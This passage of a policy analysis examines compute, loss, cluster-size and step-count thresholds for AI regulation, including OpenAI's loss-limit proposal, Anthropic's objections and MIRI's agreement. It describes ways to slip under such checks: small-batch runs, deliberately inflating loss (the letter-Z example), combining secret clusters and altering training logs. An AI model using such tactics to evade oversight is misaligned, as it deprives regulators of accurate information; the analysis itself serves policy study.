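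These examples compare numbers of parameters, but a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one, so they are weaker evidence against using compute as a threshold than against using model size. The objection about prediction is stronger. In the Pythia experiments, even models trained with identical compute acquired the same ability at different times, so no FLOP figure can mark the exact point at which a dangerous ability appears.

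Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which are a filter and only need to catch most of the models worth examining. This answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless. It's a poor answer to the opposite problem, because regulators may never examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team raised three issues that mostly concern such misses. The first is that some kinds of training add more ability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch believes started from GPT-4o, scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch guesses that the extra reasoning training took less than 10% of the pretraining compute. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive that much extra training and stay below 10²⁶ FLOP.

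Developers also use compute outside the run that produces the final model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", whose training compute usually doesn't count towards the student's total. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of its training compute. The New York State Senate's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended definition leaves them out.

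Epoch's third issue is that coding tools, web search and longer reasoning can make a model more capable after training ends. Regulators could partly address this by testing models with the tools users will have, but they would first have to select the right models. Epoch still wants to keep compute thresholds. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in models with very large compute budgets, and recommends better ways of counting compute along with more testing.

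### Equal compute at two batch sizes

Suppose two developers each use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the same model design on fresh text. One trains at the critical batch size, and the other uses batches ten times as large. By the 2018 formula, the second developer uses 5.5 times as much compute as it would need to reach the same loss at the critical batch size, so its model is about as good as one trained at that size with 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models are above the state threshold, but the second is only about as capable as a model well below it. If some abilities also require a minimum number of steps, the second model may be weaker still.

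The error is smaller under Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of the critical batch size. Training with a batch ten times that size uses only 2.5 times as much compute as training at that size.

Overstating a model's ability is a less serious mistake for a regulator than understating it. The developer has to write reports that may be unnecessary, and regulators spend time on the model until tests show how capable it is.

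Developers also have a strong reason to avoid this kind of run. At 50% utilization, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 67 million hours on H100 chips, and the second developer wastes roughly 55 million of them. In return, it can finish training sooner if it uses more chips. A company retraining its models as fast as possible during rapid AI progress might accept that waste, but this would be unusual today. None of the ten documented models exceeded the critical batch size by the 2018 definition, extrapolated from Zhang and colleagues' law. The recent models used perhaps 20% to 60% more compute than they would have with batches at Zhang and colleagues' own limit.

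### Long runs with small batches

The opposite error matters more, because a capable model could fall below the threshold and escape scrutiny. For training on fresh text, however, the 2018 formula implies a limit on how large this error can be. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens, so smaller batches can save at most half its compute. The real saving may be less, because the formula tends to overstate the efficiency of very small batches.

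| Batch relative to the critical size | Compute for the same loss | Steps for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 times |
| 1/3 | 67% | 2 times |
| 1/10 | 55% | 5.5 times |

A developer whose model would normally take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could get below the state threshold by using a third of the batch size and training for twice as many steps. Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to evade is therefore not quite right, but this loophole works only for models that would otherwise need less than twice the threshold.

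A slower run is also a poor choice while algorithms are improving quickly. Suppose the normal run takes three months and the slow one takes six. The developer could instead wait three months, adopt any better methods that had appeared, and train at the usual speed, finishing on the same day. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, waiting saves about 36% of the compute, slightly more than the slow run does. If algorithms improved more slowly, the slow run would save more than waiting, but the developer would still have delayed a product by three months, mainly to avoid some reports and tests.

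The limit of two no longer holds when the training text is repeated. In Min's experiments with the basic recipe, models trained with the largest batches never reached a validation loss as low as those trained with smaller batches, however many times they went over the text, so extra compute could not make up the difference. A regulator who knew only the total compute would underestimate the model trained with small batches.

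Developers who run short of text have a legitimate reason to train this way, since it gives them a better model. But every pass over the data uses more compute, so a large model trained on heavily repeated text is likely to cross the threshold anyway. Min's extrapolated 70-billion-parameter run, for example, would use nine times the state threshold. Smaller models trained on small, specialized collections are the most likely to stay below the threshold, and Min's experiments are also most relevant to them.

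### Larger errors from algorithms and post-training

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which estimated how quickly developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. The next table uses the same rate to put the other errors on a common scale.

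| Cause | Ability relative to the FLOP count | Size in compute | Equivalent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches in recent open models | Lower | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1 to 3 months |
| Batches ten times the critical size | Lower | 5.5 times | 11 months |
| Very small batches on fresh text | Higher | up to 2 times | up to 5 months |
| Post-training improvements | Higher | 5 to 20 times | 11 to 20 months |
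| Two years of algorithmic progress | Higher | 36 times | 24 months |

The range for post-training comes from earlier studies that Heim and Koessler cite, and it covers more than reinforcement learning. Even its low end exceeds the maximum saving from small batches. The first row is probably an upper estimate, because the recent models' designs and optimizers suit large batches.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, and other estimates are lower. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms double the effect of a training budget every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total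 is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han measured only pretraining, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help more at larger scales, so small experiments can miss part of the progress. But even at 1.9 times a year, algorithmic gains would exceed the largest possible one-time saving from small batches in just over a year, and they would keep accumulating for as long as the threshold stayed the same.

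Regulators can offset steady progress by lowering the threshold. Epoch AI warns that this may not be enough when the training process changes. If developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the same total can produce a more capable model, and nobody yet knows how much weight each kind of compute should have. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise thresholds over time, because models just above a threshold may turn out to be fairly safe and cheaper computing brings more small developers under the rules.

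### Claude models below the state threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about limits on pretraining loss. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did.

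Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, led the 2018 work on large batches. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, and that relying on it has already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

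This disclosure is stronger evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold than any of the batch-size experiments. It concerns models that people already use, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in capabilities to better algorithms. Cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, so regulators would soon have to lower it again.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap is less than tenfold for many capable models. The worry about smaller developers is reasonable but easier to fix, because lawmakers can combine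 a low compute threshold with a minimum revenue. Anthropic's proposal already applies only to large developers.

### How many models each threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above each threshold. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train released models. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

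| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These numbers aren't the same as the number of models that the laws will cover. The EU's rules don't apply to models available only elsewhere, and they may not apply to some image and video generators. But the rules could cover companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests a possible error in the April 2025 counts. They depend on outside estimates of compute, and McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated the figures for Claude. If the same is true of other closed models, fewer models will exceed 10²⁶ than forecast.

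The forecast can be used to estimate roughly how much batch size affects a regulator's workload. Raising the threshold tenfold only about halves the number of models above it. If the decline between the two thresholds is steady, correcting every model's compute total for a 1.6-fold loss of efficiency would reduce the number above 10²⁵ from 165 to about 143. Most of the 22 models that dropped out would be close to the threshold, where the choice of 10²⁵ was already somewhat arbitrary.

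Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Kumar and Manning estimated that a similar rule, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would give regulators a much steadier workload than a fixed threshold would. But they would have to know the size of the largest run, which leading laboratories usually keep secret. A model could also drop out of scope because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

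## Rules based on loss, training time or cluster size

FLOP thresholds become less accurate as algorithms improve and as developers move compute into reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would account for better algorithms, which lower the loss, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Limits on cluster size or training time are easier to apply in advance, but each covers only one factor of total compute. A limit on optimizer steps would be the least useful, since developers can often take far fewer steps without making the model weaker.

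### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so the model is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki's essay gives neither a first limit nor a starting date, as Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). But Pachocki expects "further transformative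 capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage Davidmanheim reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026).

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed set of its own code. The losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. They are much lower than the losses in the batch-size experiments, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

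*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the new rate and four and a half years at the old one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

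The faster fall may be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so several delayed improvements arrived at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The post calls this unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

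The chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without compute totals, batch sizes and step counts, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### What a loss limit would capture

Bergsma and colleagues found that models trained with the same compute but very different batch sizes can end with different losses. A FLOP threshold treats such models alike, but a loss limit would not. The evidence so far mostly suggests that, in pretraining, batch size and the number of steps affect abilities only through loss. If so, a regulator who knows the loss doesn't need to count steps.

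Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a developer who uses it reaches the limit with half the compute, so nobody has to revise the limit.

Developers can't know the final loss before training, but they can forecast it from smaller runs and watch it fall during the run. Because loss drops at the end of the learning-rate schedule, a developer would have to stop the main phase early enough to allow for that drop. The rule would also have to specify when to measure the loss, or a developer could report the higher figure from before the final phase.

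### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026 with the company's own loss curve and three objections. His main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The figures combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes results from many benchmarks in a single number.

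| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

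The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend. METR researchers offer a possible explanation, Techkoll reports. Models may also differ in how well they use long outputs, and progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly moves.

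According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no effort, for example by changing how they train, without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test contain that letter and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Each then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average by about 0.13. On OpenAI's scale, that would hide about ten months of progress at the 2026 rate. Davidmanheim agrees that such deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks loss is still harder to game than most other measures.

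The remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with software to score the model's attempts. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

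Pachocki's essay already lists several challenges for a loss limit, including that it ignores progress outside pretraining, companies are hard to compare, loss is only weakly connected to practical safety tests, and the lowest possible loss is unknown. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development, and could be part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan's evidence supports using it alongside other rules, because a low loss is a good reason to examine a model but models with a high loss may need examination too.

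### Comparing losses between companies

Loss per token depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 1,200, the loss per token is 0.67, which is below the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

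Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the document removes this difference. Several OpenAI employees responded that this adjustment would not be hard. The adjustment may also matter within OpenAI's own data, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published chart may not correct for that.

Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI used its private code, which helps because rivals' models have probably not trained on it. But a model trained mainly on code will do better on such a test than a model that is more capable overall but trained on a broader mix. Anthropic measures loss on different data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

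*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this problem with a benchmark that measures loss separately in 546 areas of English text and code. Regulators could use a similar range of texts, but they would have to keep the texts secret, since a model that has trained on them gets a misleadingly low loss. They could also compare losses across areas to find signs of deliberate distortion. A model that predicted most texts well but failed on those containing a particular letter would be easy to notice.

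### Cluster size multiplied by time

Total compute is the speed of a cluster multiplied by the time it runs. A rule could therefore restrict the number of chips, the length of the run, or both. The revoked US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large clusters as well as large models. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes the cluster threshold as a single data centre with a network speed of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. In 90 days, a cluster at that threshold could perform at most

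10²⁰ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is the capacity of about 101,000 H100s. At 50% utilization the total is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cluster passes 10²⁶, the threshold in the California and New York laws, after 23 days. A cluster one-tenth the size, which would not count as a large cluster under the order, passes it after about 230 days. A limit on cluster size therefore limits how quickly compute accumulates, but it limits the total only if training time is also capped.

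Those two runs use the same compute, but the smaller cluster has ten times as long to carry out optimizer steps. A regulator who knew the number of chips and the duration would therefore know more about serial training than one who knew only the total compute. The number of steps would still be uncertain, since a 90-day run could fit about 390,000 steps at 20 seconds each or 3.9 million at 2 seconds each. Shortening the steps takes more chips, so a time limit alone mainly restricts developers with small clusters.

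Rules for single data centres also do not cover training runs that developers spread over several sites. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which each site takes many steps before exchanging results, make such runs more practical. Harned notes that California's SB 1047, a bill that preceded the state's current law, used the same speed and network thresholds as the executive order but left out the single-site condition.

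A time limit could instead apply after training. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research. Developers could not shorten that wait by adding chips, and it would apply however they had trained the model. If AI systems were rapidly improving their own software, the wait would delay each new generation much as a longer training run would.

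### MIRI's compute limits

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in a much stricter proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Its example agreement has these limits:

| Activity | Compute | Rule |
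|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Training | above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training | above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI's training limit is a tenth of the European threshold and below the compute of several existing open models. People could keep using models trained before the agreement. The separate limit on post-training covers a gap in Pachocki's proposal. If DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as V3 used for pretraining, that stage took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over MIRI's post-training limit.

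MIRI would prefer to limit AI abilities directly. It chose to limit compute instead because developers can calculate compute before training and outsiders can check it, which are much the same reasons Heim and Koessler give. MIRI also considered the link between compute and loss but found it hard to use, because a loss figure means little until someone connects it to real abilities. MIRI set its compute limits low partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

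The agreement relies on finding clusters as well as counting operations. It sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, although MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small. For a developer with only a small cluster, the compute limit is in practice a limit on training time, because 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations at peak speed and four years at 50% utilization.

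Sevilla and colleagues' argument would normally discourage very long runs, since a developer could wait for better chips and algorithms instead. But MIRI's agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improved at a rate of only 0.1 per year, the simple formula would give a best run length of ten years. The agreement could then make long, secret runs more attractive than they are today. MIRI responds that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that inspectors might detect it.

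A developer could also combine secret clusters. Eight clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months at peak speed, or six months at 50% utilization, if the developer could link them without much waste.

A small cluster also has the advantage of not needing large batches to keep its chips busy. By the 2018 formula, a run with very small batches uses as little as half the compute of one at the critical batch size, so a model that would normally take almost 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP might just fit under the limit. Better algorithms would have a larger effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and says recent data suggest a faster decline. Its monitors would therefore probably allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement.

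### Counting optimizer steps

The European, Californian and New York laws, the revoked US order and MIRI's agreement all leave out the number of optimizer steps. This omission makes sense because lawmakers want a measure that rises with a model's ability and cost, and the step count often doesn't. Arcee's small Trinity Nano, for example, took more steps than Trinity Large.

The same number of steps can also produce very different losses, depending on the batch size. Larger batches and better optimizers such as Muon reduce the number of steps a model needs, and larger batches do the same in reinforcement learning.

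A limit on steps would therefore push developers towards larger batches. In the earlier example, a model needs at least 100,000 steps to reach some loss, and 200,000 at its critical batch size of 2 million tokens. If a law allowed only 120,000 steps, the developer could still reach that loss with batches of 10 million tokens, using three times as much compute as at the critical batch size. The model would be more expensive to train but no less capable. Only a limit below 100,000 steps would stop the developer from reaching that loss, and a better optimizer could lower that minimum.

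Inspectors would also have trouble checking the number of steps. From outside, they could estimate electricity use and count chips, but they couldn't work out the number of steps from either. With access to the network, they could count the gradient exchanges that normally end each step, but in a DiLoCo run with 32 local steps between exchanges, this would undercount the steps 32-fold.

The easiest evidence to use is in the company's own records. Training logs normally record every step, and the Adam optimizer's saved state usually includes a step counter, though a dishonest developer could alter both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. With that access, evaluators could probably check the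 steps, batch size and optimizer together, which would be far more informative than the step count alone.

### How the measures compare

A useful measure would be available before training, verifiable by outsiders and closely related to ability. The next table also includes capability tests run after training. Kaplan wants to combine these with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

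| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders measure it? | Relation to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Yes, to a good approximation | Yes, with records of chip use | Moderate, and weaker as algorithms improve |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the base model and a shared test | Strong before reinforcement learning, weak after it |
| Cluster size | Yes | Yes for large clusters, often not for small ones | Weak without the duration |
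| Training time | Yes, as a plan | Partly, by monitoring the cluster | Weak without the cluster size |
| Optimizer steps | Yes, as a plan | Only with internal records | Weak without batch size and optimizer |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the finished model | Strong for the abilities tested |

No measure does well on all three criteria, so regulators would do better to use several at different times. They could use cluster size and planned compute to choose which runs to watch, check the loss during pretraining, and test the finished model after reinforcement learning. The loss check would be most useful for a run that used little compute but reached an unusually low loss, since a FLOP threshold would miss it.

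Developers could easily add steps and batch size to the same reports, because they already record both. These figures would help regulators recognize runs that wasted compute on very large batches. For the recent open models, however, using them would change the compute estimate by a factor of 1.6 at most, and would not correct the larger errors from better algorithms and reinforcement learning.
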